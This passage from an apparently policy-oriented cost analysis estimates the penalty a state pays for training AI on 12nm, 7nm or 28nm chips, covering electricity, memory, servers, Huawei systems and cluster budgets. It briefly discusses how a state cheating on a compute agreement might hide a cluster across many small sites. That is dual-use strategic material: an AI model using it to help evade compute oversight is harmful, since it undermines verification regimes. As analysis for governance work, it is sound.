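| Reading on-chip memory | 1.3–2.4 times |
| Sending a signal along a wire | under 2 times |
| Reading external memory | 6.3 times |

External memory improved most because of high-bandwidth memory, which a designer can also attach to an older chip. Moving data within the chip improved least, so a design that moves less data can save a lot of energy on any process. Google's Norman Jouppi explains in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025) that a general-purpose processor spends most of the energy of matrix multiplication on control and on fetching numbers. A large grid of multipliers that uses each fetched number more than 100 times cuts this overhead more than tenfold, which is a bigger saving than five generations of smaller transistors brought.

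### Process and design in real chips

*Defying Moore* compares the power that a circuit needs on each process at the same clock speed. Relative to 12nm, the circuit needs 1.29 times as much power at 16nm, 0.61 times as much at 7nm, and 0.43 times as much at both 5nm and 3nm. The scaling table's two sources are Zafar's article and a 2017 set of equations by Stillmaker and Baas, which covers processes only down to 7nm.

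The 5nm figure is plausible, since it is 30% below the 7nm figure and TSMC advertised a 30% saving. The 3nm figure is probably too high, because it shows no saving over 5nm. If 3nm saved another 20–30%, its figure would be between 0.30 and 0.34, and a 12nm chip would use 2.9 to 3.3 times as much electricity as the same design at 3nm, instead of 2.3 times.

Dividing the efficiency gain between real chips by these process factors gives a rough estimate of the design effect:

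| Step | Gain in 16-bit FLOP/s per watt | Process effect | Remainder, mostly design |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 (12nm to 7nm) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| A100 to H100 (7nm to 5nm) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| V100 to H100 (12nm to 5nm) | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

A 12nm chip with the H100's design improvements would therefore use about $5,900 of electricity per H100-equivalent, compared with $8,650 for V100s. Electricity for the V100s costs $6,100 more than for an H100, of which about $3,400 is due to the older process and $2,700 to the older design.

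Over longer periods, chip design has contributed far more than the manufacturing process. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) breaks down a thousandfold gain in the inference speed of its chips over ten years. Smaller number formats made the chips 16 times faster, instructions that do more work at once made them 12.5 times faster, and skipping zeros doubled their speed. Moving from 28nm to 5nm made them only 2.5 times faster. These factors measure speed per chip, not energy, and the chips' power draw rose over the decade. A designer working at 28nm today could still use all of these improvements except the move to 5nm.

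Published efficiency trends combine both effects. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the efficiency of AI chips doubled every three years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found a gain of 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, which doubles efficiency in about 2.4 years. Between the V100 and the H100, the process effect multiplied efficiency by 2.3 in five years, a doubling only every four years. Estimating an older process's electricity bill from a general efficiency trend, as CSET's method does, therefore overstates the bill.

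### Four years of electricity in dollars

The 7.9 V100s that equal an H100 draw 2,370 W, or 3,090 W with facility overhead. Over four years they use about 108,000 kilowatt-hours, compared with 31,900 for the H100. The table gives the same calculation for the other reference chips and the simulated G7.

| Chip | Node | Watts per trillion FLOP/s | Four-year electricity per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
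| V100 | 12nm | 2.40 | $8,650 |
| A100 | 7nm | 1.28 | $4,620 |
| H100 | 5nm class | 0.71 | $2,550 |
| Rubin | 3nm | 0.45–0.58 | $1,620–$2,070 |
| G7 (simulated) | 12nm | 0.62 | $2,220 |

The G7 would use slightly less electricity than the H100 if it could be built as specified. But the H100's power rating also reflects how hard NVIDIA chose to run it. The 350-watt version of the H100 peaks at 756 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.46 W per trillion FLOP/s, a quarter less than the G7 would need.

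The electricity cost of a 28nm chip is harder to estimate, because NVIDIA never made one with matrix units. CSET's efficiency trend implies that a 28nm chip designed like the V100 would use about 2.5 times as much electricity as a 12nm one, or $21,600 worth per H100-equivalent. The Google comparison suggests a lower figure. If energy per operation improved 2.6-fold from 45nm to 7nm, including a 1.6-fold improvement from 12nm to 7nm, then it improved only 1.6-fold from 45nm to 12nm. A 28nm chip should use less energy than a 45nm one, so its electricity would cost less than about $14,000 per H100-equivalent.

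The extra $6,100 of electricity for the V100s is 18% of the H100's market price. An H100 bought at that price costs $36,550 over four years, including electricity, so a state could spend up to $3,500 on each 12nm chip, before electricity, and still match the H100's cost per FLOP.

If the H100 costs $4,000 to produce, as in the earlier illustration, its four-year total is $6,550. The V100s' electricity alone costs more than that, so even if the state got its 12nm chips for free, its cost per FLOP would be 1.3 times the H100's. A better 12nm design would need $5,900 of electricity, leaving about $600 for all the hardware needed to match an H100. That might cover the silicon but would leave little for memory or packaging.

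### When electricity changes the ranking

The older V100s are cheaper than an H100 bought at market price only as long as they save more on hardware than they add in electricity costs. They use 76,000 kilowatt-hours more than the H100 over four years, so the break-even electricity price per kilowatt-hour is the hardware saving divided by 76,000. The last column shows how long both chips would have to run before the H100 became cheaper, with electricity kept at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

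| Cost of each 12nm chip | Hardware per H100-equivalent | Break-even electricity price per kWh | Break-even service life at 8 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $7,900 | 34 cents | 17 years |
| $2,000 | $15,800 | 24 cents | 12 years |
| $3,000 | $23,700 | 13 cents | 7 years |
| $4,000 | $31,600 | 3 cents | 1.5 years |

If chips cost $2,000 or less each, no ordinary electricity price or service life would change the ranking, but at $3,000 each, fairly expensive electricity would change it.

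Electricity can't reverse the ranking against an H100 at its production cost, because the $2,000 chips needed to match it already cost more and also have a higher electricity bill. The node penalty would be 4.0 with free electricity and 3.7 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would fall toward 3.4, the ratio of the two electricity bills, as power became more expensive or the chips ran for longer.

The choice between 12nm and 7nm depends more on the price of electricity. At a 20% yield, the 7nm silicon needed to match an H100 costs about $1,800 more than 12nm silicon bought at $4,000 per wafer. But A100s (7nm) use about $4,000 less electricity than V100s (12nm) for the same work, so the 7nm chips are cheaper overall unless electricity costs less than about 3.6 cents per kWh. At a 40% yield, the break-even price is only 1 cent per kWh. A state that can make 7nm chips would therefore usually save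 money by doing so, even though it would throw away most of the dies.

The state could also save electricity by running its chips more slowly. A V100 that keeps 80% of its speed on 55% of its power uses 31% less electricity for the same work, saving $2,700 per H100-equivalent. Making up the lost speed would take two more V100s per H100-equivalent, so this saves money only if each costs less than about $1,370. If the H100 were slowed too, the V100 would use about 3.0 times as much electricity as the H100 for the same work, by NVIDIA's estimates, instead of 3.4 times.

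### From chips to whole data centres

Processors use only part of a data centre's electricity, because servers, memory and network equipment need power too. Pilz and colleagues give figures for two large machines that illustrate this. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had 27,648 V100s and needed 13 MW. Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, had 200,000 H100s and similar chips in March 2025 and needed an estimated 300 MW.

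At peak speed, Summit needed 3.8 W per trillion FLOP/s and Colossus 1.5 W, a ratio of 2.5, compared with 3.4 for the chips alone. Four years of electricity would cost $10,400 per H100-equivalent on Summit and $4,200 on Colossus, a difference of $6,200, which is almost the same as the chip-only estimate. Summit was a scientific machine with many general-purpose processors, so the match may be partly luck.

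Facility overhead makes less difference. NVIDIA quotes an overhead factor of 1.25 for its Blackwell systems and 1.1 for the newer Rubin systems, compared with 1.3 in the standard assumptions. If the leading system achieved 1.1 and the older one stayed at 1.3, the older system's electricity cost relative to the leading system's would rise by 18%.

### CloudMatrix 384 and the cost of staying at 7nm

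Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best-documented large system built from 7nm chips. It connects 384 Ascend 910C processors across 16 racks using 6,912 optical transceivers. NVIDIA's competing GB200 NVL72 puts 72 Blackwell chips, made on a 5nm-class process, in a single rack and connects them with copper.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei's CloudMatrix delivers 300,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and draws 559 kW, while Nvidia's NVL72 delivers 180,000 trillion and draws 145 kW. CloudMatrix therefore needs 1.87 W per trillion FLOP/s, 2.3 times the NVL72's 0.81 W. The firm's own article, by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, now gives a ratio of 2.5. Both ratios are analysts' estimates rather than measurements.

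The process factors in *Defying Moore* explain only 1.4 of that ratio. The rest comes from Blackwell's better design and CloudMatrix's larger optical network. The Asia Business Daily puts the 910C's computing per watt at about 60% of the H100's. NVIDIA's 7nm chip, the A100, reaches 55% of the H100's, so Huawei's design appears to be about as efficient as NVIDIA's was on that process.

Running one CloudMatrix for four years would use about $2.0 million of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. NVL72s with the same total speed would use $0.9 million. Tom's Hardware reports that power cost $56 per megawatt-hour (5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour) in some Chinese regions in 2025. That price would cut the CloudMatrix bill to $1.4 million, before the subsidies that Zuhair describes in *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency*.

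Electricity is still a small part of the cost of a data centre that uses Huawei's 910C. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one in Inner Mongolia that also uses the earlier 910B, and estimates its capital cost at $6.4 billion and its computing equipment's power at 170 MW. Four years of electricity would add about $620 million, or 9% of the combined total. That share would be higher if the chips were valued at what Huawei pays to make them.

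CloudMatrix may also be more efficient than a system China could build alone. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made the vast majority of the 910B and 910C dies, which Huawei obtained through another company. The system's efficiency therefore reflects a good 7nm process, and chips made on a state's own process could be less efficient.

### Huawei's 2026 systems

The Ascend 950, Huawei's chip for 2026, relies much more on SMIC. Epoch AI reports that SMIC makes it on its N+3 process, which fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Rubin. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported in September that systems using the 950 had entered commercial use. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported that the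 first cluster with the 950DT, the version with faster memory, began operating in mid-November.

Huawei lists a 64-chip cabinet of 950DTs at 31,100 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s and about 100 kW. That is 3.2 W per trillion FLOP/s, well above the estimate for CloudMatrix. The comparison is rough, because 100 kW may be closer to maximum than typical use. Each 950DT does about 38% less 16-bit arithmetic than a 910C. Epoch AI notes that Huawei reduced the chip's two processor dies from about 665 mm² each to about 400 mm², probably to improve yield, and that speed fell almost exactly in proportion to area.

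The 950DT is more efficient at 8 bits, where the cabinet needs 1.7 W per trillion FLOP/s. But Epoch AI doesn't expect the new chips to reduce Horinger's power needs. The site's next building, planned for 2028, would use 135 MW for about 37,000 H100-equivalents, counted at 8 bits. That is 1.7 times as much power per unit of computing as the current buildings use.

To make the systems comparable, the following table applies a facility overhead of 1.3 to the CloudMatrix, Atlas 950 and GB200 figures. The Atlas 950 is the system built from Huawei's 64-chip cabinets. The Rubin row uses NVIDIA's chip count for a 100-megawatt site, which assumes power-saving settings.

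| System | Chip's node | Watts per trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, whole facility | Four-year electricity per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit (V100) | 12nm | 3.8 | $10,400 |
| CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 7nm | 2.4–2.6 | $6,700–$7,100 |
| Atlas 950 (950DT) | SMIC N+3 | 4.2 | $11,600 |
| Colossus (H100) | 5nm class | 1.5 | $4,200 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 5nm class | 1.0 | $2,900 |
| Rubin site | 3nm | 0.6 | $1,700 |

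Huawei's latest system uses about 6.7 times as much electricity as Rubin for the same 16-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits the ratio is about 15, because Rubin gains far more speed from the smaller format. The move from 7nm to 3nm accounts for at most a factor of about 2, so most of either gap comes from chip design, the rest of the system and differences in how the companies state power. Epoch AI cites NVIDIA's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, which is well above the 1.7-fold gain at 16 bits in the table.

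Some of Huawei's extra consumption comes from its network, which the company is already improving. Huawei's next large system will connect 4,096 Ascend 960 chips. TechNode reports that the system will use 5,500 new optical units instead of 40,000 conventional modules, saving more than 550 kW. That is about 14 W per module replaced and $500,000 of electricity a year. If CloudMatrix's transceivers drew 14 W each, they would account for 17% of its power, but they are a simpler type that probably draws less. Huawei plans to release the first Ascend 960 in early 2027 and has not given the system's total power.

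## Memory, packaging and servers, and the total penalty

A 12nm chip with $100 of silicon still needs memory, a package, a circuit board, a place in a server and a network port. In a leading AI chip, these parts cost far more than the logic, and a state using older chips has to buy more of them.

### What a B200 costs to make

NVIDIA's B200, released in 2024, combines 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with two dies of about 800 mm² each, made on a 5nm-class process. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives this breakdown:

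| Part | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Logic and memory lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic (two dies) | $900 | 14% |
| Board, power delivery, assembly and test | about $500 | 8% |

The last row is what remains of the $6,400 after subtracting the others. Epoch AI includes testing there and doesn't price it separately.

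The memory cost assumes 192 GB at about $15 per gigabyte. The logic cost assumes a $17,000 wafer and a yield of around 60%. Packaging losses are the least certain cost, ranging from $420 to $1,700. NVIDIA can't recover the dies or memory from a package that fails its test, so a $1,000 loss implies that about 79% of packages work.

An analyst at Raymond James estimated a similar total of $6,000, and $3,100 for the H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000–$40,000*. The H100 figure is below the $4,000 used in the earlier illustrations. Epoch AI lists the B200's market price as $37,000, nearly six times its production cost.

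Memory costs more than logic across AI chips as a whole, not just in the B200. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the component costs of every AI chip designed by NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. Memory's share of the total rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic's stayed at 13–14%. Memory therefore already cost almost four times as much as logic in early 2024, and nearly five times as much by late 2025. These costs are modelled rather than taken from invoices, but even with every estimate at its least favourable extreme, memory's share in late 2025 was 54% and logic's was 19%.

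### Why a small logic share can help or hurt

If logic is only 14% of a chip's cost, making the logic on an older process should matter less. But an older chip does less work, so the state needs more chips, and each one needs its own supporting parts. Both effects appear in one formula:

**Hardware penalty = logic share × silicon penalty + other share × chips needed × (other cost per older chip ÷ other cost per leading chip)**

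Suppose twelve 12nm chips replace one B200 and their silicon costs twice as much in total as the B200's. If each older chip needs a twelfth of the B200's memory, packaging and board, those parts cost the same overall and the total penalty is 1.1. If each needs a third as much, the penalty is 3.7. If each needs a full set, it is 10.6.

Memory is fairly easy to divide among slower chips. A V100 has at most 32 GB, a sixth of the B200's capacity. Boards, server slots and network ports are harder to divide, because even a slow chip needs one of each.

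Servers and networks also cost more than the chip on the production baseline. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 Superchip costs up to $70,000* puts the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at about $3 million. That is $41,700 per chip, or $4,700 more than the B200's price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think tank report, uses a typical split of 71% of cluster cost for servers, 19% for the network between them and 10% for energy. At that ratio, the network adds $11,200 per chip, which brings server and network costs to about $15,800. Public estimates of what this equipment costs to make are lacking, so the calculations below assume half the market price, or $7,900.

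### The inputs

The main comparison uses the B200 as the leading chip because its production cost is better known than the cost of NVIDIA's newer Rubin. Rubin would probably give similar results at 16 bits. With 288 GB of memory and the B200's packaging costs, it would cost roughly $8,000 to make if memory cost $15 per gigabyte, or $14,000 if memory cost twice that. That is $2.10 to $3.40 per trillion FLOP/s, compared with $2.80 for the B200. The two chips also use similar amounts of power for 16-bit work.

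The total penalty is then:

**Node penalty = chips needed × (die + packaging and board + memory + server and network + electricity) ÷ the same costs for one B200**

**Chips needed = (2,250 ÷ older chip's peak) × (40% ÷ older cluster's utilisation)**

The figure of 2,250 is the B200's peak speed in trillions of 16-bit FLOP/s. Each older chip has one die of about 800 mm².

| Input | Low penalty | Central | High penalty |
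|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm chip, peak trillion FLOP/s and watts | 180, 290 W | 70, 180 W | 45, 270 W |
| 12nm chip | 500, 500 W | 190, 300 W | 125, 300 W |
| 7nm chip | 625, 380 W | 470, 460 W | 312, 400 W |
| 28nm die | $30 | $75 | $120 |
| 12nm die | $30 | $100 | $150 |
| 7nm die | $250 | $400 | $800 |
| Packaging, board and test per chip | $400 | $600 | $800 |
| Memory per gigabyte | $15 | $15 | $25 |
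| Fixed server and network cost per chip | $250 | $750 | $1,500 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 35% | 30% |

**Design quality.** The high case uses NVIDIA's own designs, the V100 at 12nm and the A100 at 7nm. The central case assumes chips 1.5 times as fast, which is roughly the gain that later design improvements could bring. Huawei's 910C supports the 7nm figure. Its two dies together reach about 780 trillion FLOP/s, which works out to 485 trillion for an area the size of the A100's. The low case assumes a speed close to that claimed for the DF1000 at 12nm, and twice the A100's speed at 7nm. The 28nm chips are scaled from the 12nm ones, with half the transistor density and a clock about 0.7 times as fast, as on the M40. They use 1.6 times as much energy per operation as the 12nm chips in the low and central cases, and 2.5 times as much in the high case.

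**Silicon.** A 12nm wafer costs $1,440 in the low case, which assumes a fab with fully written-off equipment, $4,000 in the central case and $6,000 in the high case. A 28nm wafer costs $1,500, $3,000 and $5,000 in the same three cases. Yield on both processes is 80% in the low case and 65% in the other two. A 7nm wafer costs $10,000 in all three cases, but its yield is 65% in the low case, 40% in the central case and 20% in the high case.

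**Packaging.** Epoch AI prices a packaging wafer at $17,000 for the B200's complex method and $12,000 for a simpler one. A single-die chip takes about half the B200's area, so packaging it with the simpler method would cost around $390. Boards and other parts add $250 or more.

**Memory.** The 28nm chip has 12 GB of memory, the 12nm chip 32 GB and the 7nm chip 80 GB. The high case adds a premium a state might pay if the main suppliers refused to sell to it.

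**Servers and network.** The fixed cost in the table covers the server slot and network port that every chip needs, and it is an assumption. Faster chips exchange more data, so there is also a cost of $3.50 per trillion FLOP/s, which is the B200's rate.

**Utilisation.** The older cluster has more chips to coordinate. If the share of training time spent combining results rose from 9% to 29%, the two ends of the earlier range, utilisation would fall from 40% to 31%.

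**Electricity.** This estimate uses the usual assumptions of four years, 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and an overhead factor of 1.3. By IFP's server ratings, a full server draws about 1.5 times as much power as its accelerators, for both the V100 and the B200. Electricity therefore costs $5.47 per watt of chip power over four years.

The total penalty excludes design costs because, in a large project, they are roughly the same for older and leading chips that provide equal compute. NVIDIA has spent more than $10 billion on its modern chip designs, or about $2,000 for each of the roughly five million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model. A $100 million design spread over 500,000 12nm chips adds $200 per chip, or $2,700 for enough chips to replace one B200. A small covert project would pay far more per chip for design.

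### The total penalty

Over four years, a B200 with its server, network and electricity costs about $20,900 at production cost, or 18 cents per 10¹⁸ useful FLOP. At market price, the total is about $59,400, or 52 cents per 10¹⁸ useful FLOP. The older chips are always priced at production cost because the state makes them itself.

| Older node | Case | Cost to replace one B200 | Cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Penalty against production cost | Penalty against market price |
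|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | Low | $38,000 | 34 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 28nm | Central | $104,000 | 92 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 28nm | High | $290,000 | 256 | 14 | 4.9 |
| 14/12nm | Low | $25,000 | 22 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 14/12nm | Central | $57,000 | 50 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 14/12nm | High | $128,000 | 113 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| 7nm | Low | $23,000 | 20 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 7nm | Central | $39,000 | 34 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 7nm | High | $81,000 | 71 | 3.9 | 1.4 |

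In the central case, a state making its own 12nm chips pays about as much per FLOP as a company that buys B200s from NVIDIA, and 2.7 times as much as a rival that gets B200s at cost. The low and high cases move every input in the same direction, so the true figure is more likely near the middle. The low cases also depend on designs that nobody has yet shown to work at the assumed speed and power in an independent test.

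The central 12nm case shows where the extra money goes:

| Cost | One B200 | 13.5 chips at 12nm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | $900 | $1,400 | 1.5 |
| Memory | $2,900 | $6,500 | 2.2 |
| Packaging, losses, board and test | $2,600 | $8,100 | 3.1 |
| Server and network | $7,900 | $19,200 | 2.4 |
| Electricity | $6,600 | $22,200 | 3.4 |

The older logic accounts for just over 2% of the state's bill, so even free wafers would lower the penalty only from 2.75 to 2.68. The old process is expensive because it requires more chips, and therefore more equipment to buy, house and power.

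### Which input matters most

This table changes one input at a time in the central 12nm case, using the production baseline.

| Input | Range | Resulting penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | From 500 to 125 trillion FLOP/s, with matching power | 1.6–4.0 |
| Utilisation | 40% to 30% | 2.4–3.2 |
| Fixed server and network cost | $250 to $1,500 per chip | 2.4–3.2 |
| Memory price | $6 to $25 per gigabyte | 2.6–3.0 |
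| Packaging and board | $400 to $800 per chip | 2.6–2.9 |
| Electricity price | 4 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour | 2.6–2.8 |
| Wafer price and yield | $30 to $150 per die | 2.7–2.8 |

Design quality matters far more than any other input, because a faster chip reduces the number of memory stacks, boards and ports as well as the number of dies. It is also the least tied to the process itself, since a rival can use the same design.

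Electricity has little effect here only because the range covers its price, and a higher price raises the bills for both older and leading chips. Yield matters little even at 7nm, where a drop from 65% to 20% raises the central penalty from 1.8 to 2.0.

Server and network costs could matter more than the table suggests. IFP assumed that networking costs about the same for every accelerator. If each 12nm chip needed the B200's full $7,900 of server and network equipment, the central penalty would be 7.0. That is probably too high for a chip with a twelfth of the B200's speed, which could use a slower and cheaper port. But the penalty might be closer to 7.0 for a state that could buy only standard equipment.

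IFP's method gives an independent check based on rental prices. It implies that a V100 cluster costs 5.0 times as much as a cluster of NVIDIA B300s with the same 16-bit speed, and networking makes up about two-thirds of the V100 total. For the A100 the ratio is 3.0, after halving IFP's figure for the chip's speed because it appears to include the sparsity feature. Both ratios are well above the central market penalties in the main table, mainly because they include the full network charge, the chips are older designs, and renters of old NVIDIA chips still pay NVIDIA's margin.

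The prices of two real 7nm chips support a penalty above 1, before counting servers or electricity. Epoch AI prices Huawei's 910C at $20,000, which is 1.6 times the B200's market price per 16-bit FLOP/s. It also estimates that Google paid about $3,400 for each TPU v4, its own 7nm AI chip. Matching a B200 would take about eight TPU v4s, which together would cost 4.3 times as much as producing a B200. That is close to the high case, although Google's price includes a margin for its manufacturing partner.

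### If the state can't get high-bandwidth memory

Three companies make nearly all HBM, and a state caught cheating on an agreement might lose access to them. China has already lost access because of US export controls, which effectively closed the Chinese market after December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks to China that month. Even permitted buyers face a shortage, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027.

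The obvious substitute for HBM is ordinary server or graphics memory, which used to be much cheaper. TrendForce (2025) put the previous price of HBM3e, the kind used in the B200, at four to five times that of DDR5, the standard server memory. It expected that multiple to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. According to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), server DDR5 has earned suppliers more per wafer than HBM since the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes HBM as selling at close to the same price as conventional memory.

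Not every price series agrees. S&P Global (2026) forecasts a price of $0.79 for Samsung's conventional memory in 2026. The unit appears to be a gigabit, which would make the price about $6 per gigabyte, still well below HBM. The price gap may also reopen, because analysts cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) expect HBM prices to rise by more than 50% in 2027, and UBS expects 79%.

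Switching to memory at $6 per gigabyte would save $288, or about 7% of a 12nm chip's four-year cost of $4,235. The switch saves money only if it slows training by less than about 7%, and a state would make it out of necessity rather than to save money.

The slowdown depends on how much of the work is limited by memory bandwidth. Under the formula in *Defying Moore*, halving the bandwidth doubles the time spent on that work and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives the central estimate of the 12nm penalty for two mixes of work, with the cheaper memory included.

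| Memory bandwidth | 10% bandwidth-bound | 25% bandwidth-bound (BERT on a V100) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| A quarter | 3.3 | 4.5 |

Losing HBM could therefore raise the penalty from 2.7 to as much as 4.5, more than any plausible change in HBM's price would. But slow chips need less bandwidth each. By IFP's figures, a V100 server has about 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth per 16-bit FLOP/s as a B200 server. A designer could give up some of that bandwidth and still have a reasonably balanced chip. Stacked memory like the DF1000's is another way to do without HBM.

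### How the results compare with CSET's

The central penalties of 2.7 at 12nm and 5.0 at 28nm are close to the ratios of 2.4–2.9 and 5.2–7.1 reconstructed from CSET's prices. The agreement is partly luck, because the CSET method leaves out memory, servers and networks but overstates the older chip's electricity use, and these errors shift the ratio in opposite directions.

Only the high case at 28nm exceeds CSET's tenfold figure. Buteau, in *Compute is not a commodity*, cites an estimate that leading-node AI chips are about 33 times as cost-effective as trailing-node ones. In the CSET reconstruction, the penalty is that high only for chips made on a 90nm or older process.

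### Why Epoch's trend is much steeper

Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100, a 16nm chip from 2016. The penalty for staying at 16nm is less than a tenth of that 37-fold difference.

Performance in this trend means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The GB300 does 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which scores 60,000. That is about 200 times the P100's score, and the increase has four parts:

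| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More silicon (two dies of about 800 mm² against one of 610 mm²) | 2.6 |
| More transistors per square millimetre | 5.2 |
| More 16-bit work per transistor | 9.8 |
| Faster 4-bit arithmetic, after weighting by bits | 1.5 |

Smaller transistors account for the 5.2 and for whatever part of the 9.8 comes from faster clocks. Most of the 9.8 comes from matrix units and other design changes, and the 1.5 comes from number formats. A state designing a 16nm chip today could use these design changes and number formats. The 1.5 understates the benefit of smaller formats because it is weighted by bits. Training that works at 4 bits instead of 16 would run six times as fast on a GB300.

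Dividing 37 by the design and format factors leaves 2.5, which is close to the central 12nm penalty but measures something different. It means that, at NVIDIA's prices, a dollar buys 2.5 times as many transistors in a GB300 as in a P100, excluding electricity, servers and networking.

Inconsistent pricing also distorts the trend. Epoch AI values NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay and Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an NVIDIA H100 in late 2025, while NVIDIA's newer GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much as the H100. Much of the TPU's lead comes from leaving out the chip designer's margin. The 12nm penalty also shifts between 1.0 and 2.7 depending on whether the baseline includes that margin.

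## What a training run would cost a state, and who could pay

A state that makes its own 12nm chips pays about 2.7 times as much per FLOP as a rival that gets leading chips at production cost. Multiplying the central cost estimates by the size of a training run turns that ratio into dollars:

| Training run | Leading chips at production cost | Leading chips at market price | 7nm | 12nm | 28nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
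| 10²⁴ FLOP | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | $0.9 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $1.8 million | $5.2 million | $3.4 million | $5.0 million | $9.2 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $18 million | $52 million | $34 million | $50 million | $92 million |

Even at 10²⁶ FLOP, using 12nm chips adds only about $32 million to the production cost, which is trivial for a government. But these figures include only each run's share of the cost of a cluster that operates for four years, and a 90-day run uses about a sixteenth of that time. A state that had to build the cluster first would pay its full cost up front.

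### The up-front bill

In 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), an H100 at 40% utilisation performs 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would need about 32,500 H100s, or about 257,000 chips as fast as NVIDIA's 12nm V100.

The next table gives the cost of building a cluster of V100-class chips and running it for 90 days. It uses the central prices from the penalty estimate and assumes that the state can already get 12nm wafers at $4,000 each. The building cost is a round-number assumption of $10 million per megawatt of site power.

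| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100-class chips | 2,570 | 25,700 | 257,000 |
| Site power | 1.5 MW | 15 MW | 150 MW |
| Wafers | $0.3 million | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| Packaging, boards and memory | $2.8 million | $28 million | $278 million |
| Servers and network | $3.1 million | $31 million | $305 million |
| Building and power supply | $15 million | $150 million | $1,500 million |
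| Electricity for 90 days | $0.3 million | $2.6 million | $26 million |
| Chip design | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Total** | **$120 million** | **$310 million** | **$2,200 million** |

Wafers make up about 1% of the largest bill. At a yield of 65%, about 41 of the 63 dies on each wafer work, so the run takes 6,300 wafers. They would cost $38 million at $6,000 each, or $9 million if the state made them in its own fab and had written off the equipment.

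The finished computers cost about $610 million, 24 times as much as the wafers, and that could easily rise above $1 billion. At 30% utilisation, the state would need 343,000 chips, which at the high-case prices would cost about $3,700 each including servers and network, or $1.3 billion in total. If the state could buy only standard server and network equipment, at $7,900 per chip, the computers would cost $2.3 billion with the original 257,000 chips. A better 12nm design would lower the cost. A chip 1.5 times as fast as the V100, which the central estimate assumes, would cut the cost of the computers to about $500 million and the site's power to 113 MW, even at 35% utilisation.

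The building is the most expensive item, and the node penalties don't include it. But it lasts much longer than the chips, and adding its cost, spread over 15 years, would raise the central 12nm penalty only from 2.7 to 2.9. A state could also avoid much of that cost by using an old factory that already had a large power connection.

Hiding a 150 MW site would be difficult, but the state could split it into smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart think that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, and that covertly setting up hundreds of megawatts for a distributed run would be hard but feasible. Dividing 257,000 V100-class chips into clusters of 5,000 would take 52 sites of about 3 MW each. The state would have to connect these sites, and training across so many would probably lower utilisation.

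Memory is harder to budget for than anything else in the table. The largest cluster needs 8.2 million gigabytes, or about 514,000 stacks of 16 GB, which is 7% of the seven million stacks Samsung shipped to China in one month of 2024. But *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, describes long-term contracts tying up so much production that extra capacity may be unavailable at any price. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. Paying $60 per gigabyte instead of $15 would add $370 million to the cluster's cost.

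At 10²⁴ FLOP, the chip design costs more than everything else combined. A state that reused an existing design would pay about $21 million. If the design instead cost $8.6 million, as Khazraee and colleagues estimated for a simple 16nm deep learning chip, the total would be about $30 million.

A government has already paid for Summit, a machine in the middle of this range with 27,648 V100s. If it reached 40% utilisation, it could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 84 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.3 years.

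### If the state has to build a fab

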